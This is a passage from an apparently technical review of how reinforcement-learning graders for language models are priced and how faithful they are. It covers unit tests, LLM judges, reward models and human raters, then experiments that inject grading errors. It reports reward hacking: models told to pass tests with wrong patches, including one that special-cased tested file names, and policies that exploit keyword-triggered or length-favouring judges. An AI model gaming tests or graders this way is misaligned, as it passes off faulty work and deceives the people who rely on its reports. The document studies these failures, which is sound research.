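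Reward models cost more to build. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) gives the cost as *n* × (*C*roll + *e* × *C*train), where *n* is the number of example rollouts, *C*roll the cost of generating one, *C*train the cost of training on it once, and *e* the number of passes through the examples. This formula leaves out the cost of labelling the examples, which can be the largest item. The Skywork annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. At the stated prices, their labels cost between $8,000 and $80,000.

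Training a judge can be cheap. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the cost at about $690 for a judge with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which works out at roughly $3 an hour for each H100, a widely used data-centre GPU.

### Tests and environments

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper on training for software repair tasks, reports that grading a rollout with tests took 15 to 16 seconds on average. If each rollout's tests occupy one processor core and a core rents for 5 cents an hour, a label from tests costs about $0.0002.

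Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, gathered information on the price of training tasks from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that sell the tasks. Most prices were between $200 and $2,000 per task, with rare cases at $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. These prices cover the instructions and the software environment as well as the tests used for grading. For tasks that involve using a website, the seller also has to build a replica of the site. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a typical price of $20,000 per site, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A single replica can serve hundreds of tasks.

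If the policy attempts a $200 task 64 times, the task adds $3.13 to the cost of each label, nearly as much as a lawyer's comparison at the lower rate. A $2,000 task adds $31. These figures fall to $0.63 and $6.25 if a developer uses each task five times with 64 rollouts each time, as Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes. Mechanize argues that developers should pay more for tasks because each one uses $2,400 of computing over its lifetime. But Mechanize sells such tasks, and its estimate assumes a price of $15 per million tokens, probably more than a developer pays to run its own model.

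Existing tests, such as those in public code repositories, are already written but still need to be set up. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dockerless* that developers must recreate each repository's software environment, find the relevant tests, and write scripts to run them and read the results. Automated tools can do this for only some repositories.

Rubrics, like formal specifications, can cost a lot per task. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took 17.7 minutes per rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour, while an LLM wrote rubrics for 2 cents each. Spread over 26 labels per question, as in the run that Guo and colleagues describe, a clinician's rubric adds $1.13 to the cost of each label, about 35 times what it cost to judge a therapy conversation.

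### Pricing a run of 128,000 labels

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic for 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step, which required 128,000 labels. A program checked the answers, so grading cost almost nothing. The table shows what labels from other sources would cost for a batch of 1,000, a run of this size, and a run a hundred times larger.

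The row for commissioned tests is based on a price of $200 and 256 rollouts per task. The reward models are trained on 66,000 pairs, the number Guo and colleagues used, at a computing cost of $690. An AI-labelled pair costs 1 cent, the amount Banerjee and colleagues paid to generate a conversation and have an LLM judge vote on it 32 times. A human-labelled pair costs $1.30.

| Source | Running cost per label | 1,000 labels | 128,000 labels | 12.8 million labels |
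|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests, already set up | $0.0002 | under $1 | $28 | $2,800 |
| Commissioned tests | $0.0002 | $800 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Reward model, AI-labelled pairs | $0.00004 | $1,350 | $1,360 | $1,900 |
| Reward model, human-labelled pairs | $0.00004 | $86,500 | $86,500 | $87,000 |
| LLM judge, one criterion | $0.0004 | under $1 | $47 | $4,700 |
| LLM judge, therapy conversation | $0.032 | $32 | $4,100 | $410,000 |
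| LLM judge, long report | $0.27 | $270 | $35,000 | $3.5 million |
| Crowd worker, simple judgment | $0.083 | $83 | $10,600 | $1.1 million |
| Crowd worker, preference | $1.30 | $1,300 | $166,000 | $17 million |
| Lawyer, comparison at $125 an hour | $4.00 | $4,000 | $512,000 | $51 million |

These ten prices cover different kinds of work. For example, a crowd worker who can recognize hate speech for 8 cents can't assess a contract at that price.

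The cost ranking changes with the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, asking crowd workers directly is slightly cheaper than building even the cheaper reward model. For 128,000 labels, the reward model trained on human-labelled pairs costs about half as much as asking crowd workers directly, but 21 times as much as an LLM judge at 3.2 cents per label. For 12.8 million labels, that reward model costs about a fifth as much as the judge. The two cost the same at about 2.7 million labels ($86,500 / ($0.032 − $0.00004)).

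Commissioned tests cost 78 cents per label at both of the larger volumes, because the bigger run needs a hundred times as many tasks to produce a hundred times as many labels. If the developer instead copied the arithmetic run's design, with 32,000 different questions and only four rollouts for each, the tests would cost $6.4 million at $200 per task, or $50 per label.

The Qwen Team rated unit tests and LLM judges as scalable, but not expert review. The figures for expert review support that rating, since 128,000 comparisons at 1.92 minutes each would take a lawyer about two years of full-time work, and the larger run would take two centuries. Existing tests are clearly scalable, but tests written to order can cost as much per label as human raters. Whether LLM judges are scalable depends on the length of the output, since the price varies more than 700-fold between a single criterion and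 a long report.

### Auditing, replacement and delay

The table leaves out the cost of checking whether a grader is still accurate. Measuring an error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 expert labels. At $4 each, those labels cost $4,000, about as much as all 128,000 of the therapy judge's labels. The policy's outputs change during training, so the developer has to repeat the check, and ten checks would cost $40,000. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the policy can at most halve the number of expert labels required.

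Audits of real judges are expensive too. The protocol for checking the *DRBench Pro* judges called for two independent human labels on each of 3,695 criterion judgments. If each label took a minute at $35 an hour, the audit cost about $4,300, nearly seven times the $629 spent on judging all the reports in the benchmark's main evaluation.

A developer may also have to replace a grader that the policy has learned to exploit. Replacing the AI-labelled reward model ten times would cost about $13,500, compared with $865,000 for the human-labelled one if each replacement needed a full set of new pairs. Test suites need revision too, and one founder told Barber and Denain that checking a task against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

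A spoiled training run adds to the cost. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) used about 64 H100-hours per run, which would cost around $190 at $3 an hour. *RubricEM* (2026), which trained a model to write research reports, reserved 10,368 H100-hours for its main run, or about $31,000 at the same rate.

Human labels also delay training. In reinforcement learning, each batch of rollouts comes from the latest version of the policy, so the developer can't collect all the labels in advance. If each step needs 256 labels and collecting them takes a day, 500 steps take 500 days. Reserving eight H100s for that long would cost $288,000, more than the crowd workers' preferences. This is a strong reason to train a reward model on human labels instead of having people score the rollouts directly.

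Automatic graders can slow training too. *RollPacker* (2025), a study of training speed, found that slow code tests could raise grading to nearly 22% of training time. It also notes that developers often reserve some GPUs, such as a quarter of the total, for the judge. In *SeekJudge* (2026), judging while rollouts were still in progress cut overhead, mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round.

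Grading time matters less when rollouts are long. In the coding runs that Zeng and colleagues timed, rollouts averaged 2,308 seconds. The slowest grader, a model that explores the code before scoring it, took only 7% of the total time.

### Price and worth

A label that takes longer to produce isn't necessarily more informative. In the legal study, rubric scores took about two and a half times as long as comparisons but ranked the better document first only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for comparisons. The researchers created the quality differences by instructing a model to write better or worse documents, so these percentages measure only how well each method detected those differences.

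Extra time spent on judging sometimes produces better labels. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) compares a judge that only reads the code with one that runs it and evaluates the resulting video. The second judge roughly doubled the time per training step, from 296 to 579 seconds, but its verdicts matched people's 87.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the first.

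Small differences in price can also come with large differences in training results. Plesner and colleagues trained a model on simple Python problems, using two LLM judges of different sizes in place of the tests. The model's best score on the real tests was 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one, compared with 0.900 when it trained on the tests. They did only one run with each judge, so chance may account for some of the gap.

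Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal cost by training models on fixed sets of preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. A few hundred dollars of AI-labelled pairs brought most of the achievable improvement, while $1,000 bought only 769 human-labelled pairs, too few to make much difference on most tasks. With $13,000 of human-labelled pairs, two of the three models became more helpful than they had with any amount of AI-labelled data, but none wrote better summaries. One widely used set of human preferences produced much worse models than another, although the study priced both at $1.30 per pair.

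An LLM judge decided which models were better, and it may have favoured the ones trained on another LLM's preferences. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with each of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

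## Agreement studies: how often each source matches what people wanted

*The Verification Horizon* rates LLM judges and human experts as faithful and unit tests as unfaithful. Agreement studies can check these ratings by comparing a grader's verdicts with trusted judgments of ordinary outputs. Most of the recent studies cover software, health advice and office work.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

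Much of the evidence on tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from twelve popular Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Some come from the original human fix, and others check that existing features still work.

Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of these projects. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

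The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect inconsistent or changing standards. Dividing each model's merge rate by 68% adjusts for this, so a merge rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it.

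Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, faults that tests of a program's behaviour can't detect. The models had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor could, so the merge rates probably understate how useful the models would be in practice. The comparison is still a fair check on the tests, because the tests also graded first attempts.

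The maintainers found few cases of the opposite error, in which the tests reject a valid patch. The 31 failed patches covered 27 bug reports, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those reports. Because the sample is so small, the true share of reports could be as high as 19%.

### Tests that reject good work

SWE-bench Verified still contains tests that reject valid fixes, even though annotators had screened it to remove them. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined 40 tasks that five leading systems all failed and judged 14 of them invalid. OpenAI later audited 138 hard tasks and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). Those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the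 benchmark.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents investigated these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the overall share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. It sorted the faults into four types, which the earlier sorting example can illustrate:

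- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, such as where to put accented names.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, as when no two customers in the test data share a surname.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour, for example by asking for a sort by first name when the tests expect surnames.

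Low coverage lets bad patches pass, while the other faults mainly make good patches fail. The engineers named low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) went further and repaired the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the tasks that audits had flagged, and the project changed or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes 228 tasks where the only specific change was to the grading setup or a note about the environment. For example, some fixes narrowed a script that ran a whole repository's tests. Such a fault need not have produced a wrong verdict. In another 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions did not state. One test expected an application to be called "Sample",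 while models that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app".

Benchmarks get more scrutiny than the tasks developers use for training. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Two LLMs compared each check in the new tests with the bug report. When either LLM suspected that a check was unfair, AI agents wrote a fix that followed the report but differed from the reference fix on the suspicious detail, then ran the tests on it. The task counted as flawed if the tests rejected a fix that the LLMs considered reasonable. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had tests that could reject good work.

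Because LLMs decided what was reasonable, two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious checks without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the report nor the code settled the detail. The repairs gave further evidence, because a small model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight when the team added the missing requirement to the report, while its results did not change on tasks left as they were. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

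In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who sees a model fail every attempt at a task might conclude that the task is hard, when in fact the tests are wrong.

### Tests that accept bad work

Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests, all written by the small model before any training on these tasks. They counted a patch as wrong only if both LLMs judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something the reference fix did not break. 26.1% of the patches met this standard, and another 37.3% remained unclear. When two people checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12, so the 26.1% may include some good patches. But the rule also misses patches that fix only part of the bug.

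Stronger models also pass tests with faulty work. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements that the patch might violate and wrote new tests for them. It kept only tests that the reference solution passed, and a second agent removed those that checked for something the task had not requested. The patch failed at least one remaining test in 34.4% of the attempts. Counting these as failures lowers the models' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. One patch that was supposed to make a compressed file smaller cut off the end of the data, leaving the file invalid.

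Estimates like these depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Rajan checked 873 patches from an open coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case that the bug report described. An LLM reviewer judged only 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences on described cases were harmless, such as a change in formatting.

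The same thing happened with DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks in *TestJack*. Rajan found that 542 of 1,344 passing patches (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement, but a strict series of LLM reviews confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Yao and colleagues had rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on that benchmark. The two audits covered different attempts and models, but much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% probably comes from their different rules for confirming errors. No human labelled the patches in Rajan's audit, so it can't show which rule better matches what users would think.

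Rajan also tested whether a model that was trying to cheat could get a wrong patch accepted. Claude Sonnet 4 was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and proposed patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. It succeeded on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). One of its patches applied security settings only to the exact file names used in the test. An earlier version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6%, but it had counted correct fixes as cheats on three of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, or 32.0% when it could not see the reference fix.

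These rates depend on the attacker as well as the tests. They don't measure faithfulness on ordinary outputs, because the model was told to cheat, or exploitability, because no policy trained on the tests. They do show that weak tests are easy to overlook. Dan and colleagues listed insufficient tests as the main fault in only 34 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but after their repairs, Sonnet 5.5 still got wrong patches accepted on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. A reviewer can spot an unfair requirement by reading the test, but a missing test may go unnoticed until someone submits a wrong patch that it would have caught.

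### LLM judges and learned graders

The Qwen Team compared its rubric judge with human annotators on 671 web development tasks, using pages built by eight models. The judge used each page's code and screenshots to score a checklist of about 26 items. The team tried two models as the judge, each with a default prompt and a stricter one.

| Judge model | Correlation with the human ranking of the eight models | Agreement on 15,698 single comparisons |
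|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 40.4% (default), 41.4% (strict) |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2% (default), 36.1% (strict) |

The 34% agreement is probably so low because of ties. If people call many comparisons a draw and the judge nearly always prefers one page, nearly every draw counts as a disagreement. On a two-way choice, 34% would be worse than tossing a coin, and a judge that was usually wrong would rank the models almost backwards.

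For example, suppose people prefer model A's page in 35% of comparisons, prefer model B's in 15%, and call the other 50% a draw. The judge never calls a draw. When people have a preference, it picks the same page 70% of the time, and when they don't, it picks at random. The judge then agrees with people in only 35% of all comparisons (70% of 50%). But it prefers A in 54% of them:

(0.7 × 35%) + (0.3 × 15%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 54%

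Eight models form 28 pairs, so 15,698 comparisons give about 560 per pair. Over 560 comparisons, a judge that prefers A 54% of the time has about a 97% chance of placing A ahead of B. Its mistakes on individual pages mostly cancel out, as long as they don't favour one of the models.

The ranking figures also rest on much less evidence than one might expect from the number of comparisons. *The Verification Horizon* reports a second measure of rank correlation, Kendall's τ, from which we can calculate how many of the 28 pairs of models each judge put in the wrong order. Qwen3.6-Max got three wrong and Qwen3.7-Plus got four. Qwen3.6-Max therefore ranked only one more pair correctly, while Qwen3.7-Plus agreed with people on 971 more individual comparisons under the default prompt.

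Choosing between models requires only a correct ranking. But GRPO compares rollouts from the same policy on the same task, so agreement on single comparisons is a closer guide to the quality of its training signal. It is still a rough guide, because random errors also average out over many training steps.

In other fields, automatic graders agree with experts almost as often as experts agree with each other. For example, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a set of professional tasks, such as preparing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, in which experts compare work from their own occupation. OpenAI trained a model to predict the experts' choices, as learned reward models do. On the 220 tasks tested, the model agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour. OpenAI still recommends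 expert grading and does not consider the model a full substitute.

HealthBench, a benchmark of AI answers to health questions, gives a similar result. Physicians decided whether each answer met a given criterion, such as recommending emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with a macro F1 score of 0.709. The F1 score for "met" is high only if physicians agree with most of the grader's "met" marks and the grader also finds most of the answers they marked as met. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always marked "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

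*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapted HealthBench for Japan, found a slightly larger gap between LLM graders and physicians. On 52 of the original English cases, the graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 on a similar measure, while physicians judged against one another scored 0.728.

LLM judges seem to do worse when the right answer depends on what code will do. The Qwen Team also built a judge to check the quality of training tasks, and compared its verdicts with human labels. Its F1 score was 0.91–0.95 on whether the instructions were clear, but only 0.75–0.81 on whether the tests matched them. Rajan asked an LLM judge whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches, then ran the tests. Of the 61 "yes" verdicts that could be checked this way, only 31 were right. In 14 of the others, the new test rejected even the correct fix, and in 16 it let the wrong patch through. The sample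 is small, covering only eight tasks, but a judge with this error rate would be a poor replacement for running the code.

### Experts as the reference

If experts agree with one another 71% of the time, a grader can still score above 71%, because a grader that always sided with the majority would agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other.

Suppose a share *m* of experts prefers the more popular output in each comparison. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)², while a grader that always picks the popular output agrees with a random expert with probability *m*. If every comparison splits the experts 82 to 18, two experts agree about 71% of the time, but the grader agrees with an expert 82% of the time. If instead the experts are unanimous on 42% of the comparisons and evenly divided on the other 58%, two experts still agree 71%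 of the time. But no grader can then do better than 71%, because either choice in a divided comparison matches only half the experts.

Every other way of reaching 71% gives a limit between these two. The GDPval grader, at 66%, is therefore 5 to 16 points below the best possible score, and the agreement rate between experts isn't enough to narrow that range.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how strict each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from how particular physicians reacted to particular cases and from inconsistency. Removing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would therefore barely reduce the disagreement.

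The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher than usual when the medical evidence itself was unsettled. Better-written tasks could therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. The Qwen Team likewise found that a good rubric made human raters more consistent, partly because it stopped them from rewarding pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

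Experts also disagree most about borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. GRPO training depends on comparing rollouts from the same policy on the same task, which are often of similar quality, so many of these comparisons may be close calls.

People can disagree even when they want the same thing. A maintainer who rejects a patch that the project once merged may be stricter than usual that day, or may not know why the patch was written that way. Asking more raters reduces the first problem, and giving them more information reduces the second. But if one customer wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, a grader has no single intent to match, and a majority vote will overrule one of them.

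The true reward depends on what the people who set the task wanted, and expert reviewers are often not those people. The HealthBench physicians did not ask the health questions, and the GDPval graders were not the clients. The maintainers come closer because they set the standards for their own projects. Even expert review is usually a proxy, so the Qwen Team's "yes" for its faithfulness can only mean that no better reference is available.

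### The figures side by side

| Source | Reference standard | Result | Main error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' merge decisions | Models score 24 points higher on the tests, after adjustment | Accepting patches that maintainers reject |
| Tests, SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | Engineers, and AI agents with a researcher | About 30% of tasks broken | Rejecting good patches |
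| Tests, SWE-Gym (Zhang and colleagues) | LLM verdicts backed by running code | 55% of tasks can reject a good fix; 26% of passing patches are wrong | Both kinds |
| Tests, five benchmarks (Yao and colleagues) | New tests based on the task's requirements | 34% of passing attempts fail | Accepting bad patches (the audit covered only passes) |
| LLM judge, web pages (*The Verification Horizon*) | Human annotators | 0.81–0.91 for rankings; 34–41% for single comparisons | Unknown |
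| LLM judge, health answers (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Physicians | Macro F1 of 0.71 | Unknown |
| LLM judge, new software tests (Rajan) | Running the code | 31 of 61 "yes" verdicts right | Accepting useless tests (the check covered only "yes" verdicts) |
| Learned grader, office work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Experts in the occupation | 66% agreement | None defined for a choice between two outputs |
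| Expert, office work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Another expert | 71% agreement | None defined, since neither expert is the standard |
| Physician, health answers (*JHealthBench-L*) | Another physician | 76% agreement | None defined, since neither physician is the standard |
| Maintainer, human patches | The project's earlier decision to merge | 68% accepted | Rejecting accepted patches (the sample had no others) |

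The rows count different things. A task with one unfair check may still grade most patches correctly, so "55% of tasks" doesn't mean that 55% of verdicts are wrong. The level of agreement expected by chance also varies. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time on a two-way choice without ties, whereas two HealthBench physicians who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would agree 65% of the time. Some audits looked only at outputs that had passed, so they could find outputs that were wrongly passed but not ones that were wrongly failed.

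Comparisons within a single study are safer. They suggest that automatic graders come close to individual experts on office work and health answers. If a typical expert is the standard, this supports the Qwen Team's description of LLM judges as faithful. The criticism of unit tests is also well supported, but "a thin layer of intent" describes only part of the problem, because many tests also require things that nobody asked for.

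None of these figures predicts what will happen when a policy trains against the grader, because the policy can learn to trigger a systematic error. At first, such an error may be too rare to show up in an agreement study. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that cites a made-up expert review, and one answer in a thousand currently does so. A study of 500 answers would have a 61% chance of containing no such answer. In a much larger study, the error would lower the judge's agreement rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

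When the Qwen Team used judges of code and screenshots as the reward, policies learned to earn higher scores by writing longer and longer page code. Poor agreement doesn't reliably predict the results of training either, because training on tests with known gaps sometimes does little damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), small models trained on such tests finished only 0.20 points behind models trained on much more thorough ones.

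## Experiments with grading errors put in on purpose

To find out how a policy responds to a grader's errors, several groups of researchers took tasks that already had an exact grader, such as arithmetic, and added known kinds of errors to the scores. They trained a policy on the altered scores and used the exact grader to track the true reward. Because they knew both rewards throughout training, they could check whether equally inaccurate graders are also equally exploitable.

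### Why the sign of Youden's J matters

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what random grading errors should do to GRPO. Suppose every output is either good or bad. The grader accepts a share *g* of the good outputs and a share *b* of the bad ones, so Youden's J is *g* − *b*. If a share *p* of the policy's outputs is bad, the average reward is

*q* = (1 − *p*)*g* + *pb*

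and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). By GRPO's formula, the average push is (*g* − *q*)/σ for a good output and (*b* − *q*)/σ for a bad one, and the difference between them is

(*g* − *b*)/σ = J/σ

Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides the direction of learning. If J is above zero, good outputs become more likely. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is below zero, the policy gets worse. The speed also depends on *p*:

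rate of change of *p* = −η × (J/σ) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

Here η is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. One factor of *p*(1 − *p*) appears because a group of only good or only bad outputs gives no information about which kind is better. The other appears because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the policy's internal numbers change.

As long as J stays positive, *p* keeps falling towards zero, and noise in the grader affects only how fast it falls. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python tasks, and its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

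How much grading errors slow learning depends on how good the policy already is. If half the outputs are bad, a perfect grader gives good outputs an average push of +1 and bad ones −1. A grader that accepts 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones gives +0.8 and −0.8, so the policy learns 80% as fast. But if only 1% of outputs are bad, a perfect grader's rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation raises the difference between the two pushes to about 10. The imperfect grader still rejects a tenth of the good outputs, so its rewards vary more and the difference is only 2.6. The policy then learns about a quarter as fast as with perfect grading.

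In this model, random errors raise the cost of training, as a higher price per label would, because the developer needs more rollouts and labels to make the same progress. The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good or bad. It also assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds, since otherwise training has no good outputs to reinforce.

### How much random error training tolerates

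Plesner and colleagues tested random errors on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and evaluated it on 90 others with the real tests. In the main experiment, each group of 16 rollouts had a set probability of having all its test results inverted. The scores below are the average share of tests passed late in training, over three to six runs per setting.

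| Groups inverted | Score on the real tests | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

With up to 20% noise, the policy scored within about one point of training without noise, but the intervals include losses of three points or more. The intervals also cover only the variation between training runs, and results might differ on another set of 90 problems.

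Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild error. It reverses every push in the group, so with 20% of groups inverted, the average push still points in the right direction, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times its clean size. Real graders are more likely to misjudge single outputs, which scrambles the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues compared three kinds of inversion, each at a rate of 10%. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, to 0.864 when they inverted individual rollouts, and to 0.854 when they inverted individual test results. They ran each of the last two experiments only twice.

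Some of the learning may also have come from a part of the reward that was never corrupted, a penalty for answers without a code block. The untrained model scored 0.487, partly because it often ran out of space before finishing an answer. The penalty could have taught it to finish, which would have raised its score even if the test results were uninformative.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and flipped the labels of individual rollouts. They varied the error rates from 0 to 50%, separately for right and wrong answers, and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per question. More rollouts raised accuracy at every noise level but didn't close the gap between noisy and clean training.

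Extra compute made up for label noise only when the difference in rollouts was larger. With 30% of labels flipped, the larger model did better with 64 rollouts per question than with clean labels and 4 rollouts.

This does not directly refute Rad and colleagues, because their prediction is about training for longer. Mitsuhashi and colleagues added rollouts to each step but stopped every run after one pass through the questions. They report that training had levelled off by then, but also that heavy noise greatly increased the number of steps needed. Very slow progress near the end, as in the calculation with 1% bad outputs, can look like a ceiling.

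They also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the formulas they fitted to their results offer little support for this. For the larger model, the formula predicts that a 30% rate of either error on its own would *raise* final accuracy by about 8 points. For the smaller model, it predicts a loss of 6 points from false positives and only 2 from false negatives. Neither prediction deserves much trust, because they ran each setting only once and fitted a simple curve to all the results. Plesner and colleagues couldn't settle the question either, because swapping the two rates in their experiment with unequal error rates leaves the pushes on test-scored answers statistically the same.

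### Two graders with the same J

All these experiments used errors that a policy can't learn to cause. Suppose a developer is choosing between two graders. Grader A errs at random, accepting 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Grader B accepts every good output and the 20% of bad outputs that contain a certain keyword.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 90% | 100% |
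| Bad outputs accepted at the start | 10% | 20% |
| J at the start | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad outputs accepted once the policy always uses the keyword | 10% | 100% |
| J at that point | 0.8 | 0 |

If half the outputs are bad at the start, both graders are right 90% of the time and would score as equally faithful in an agreement study. The policy would also initially learn at almost the same speed under either one.

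The difference appears when we separate the bad outputs with the keyword from those without it. Grader B accepts 60% of all outputs, so σ is 0.49. Good outputs and bad outputs with the keyword both get a push of +0.82, while bad outputs without it get −1.22. Training therefore promotes a fifth of the bad outputs as strongly as the good ones, even though the average push on bad outputs is −0.82.

Once every output contains the keyword, grader B gives all rollouts the same reward and learning stops. A policy that is always wrong can get an average reward of 1 from grader B, but only 0.1 from grader A.

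Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger keyword that the policy never writes, for example, would do no harm. If the policy does write it, how good the policy will be when learning stops depends on whether the keyword tends to come with better or worse answers.

### Errors that a policy can trigger or avoid

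Egashira and colleagues added rules like grader B's to an exact checker of sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 21% of these questions correctly and OLMo3-7B 16%. The table shows both models' accuracy after 500 training steps.

| Error added to the exact grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% |
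| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of random errors and systematic false negatives as a delay. When half of OLMo's right answers were rejected at random, its score at the end of the run was still about 13 points lower than without the errors. Systematic false negatives did less damage because the models could learn to avoid them. For example, when the checker rejected the usual maths format, the models switched to another.

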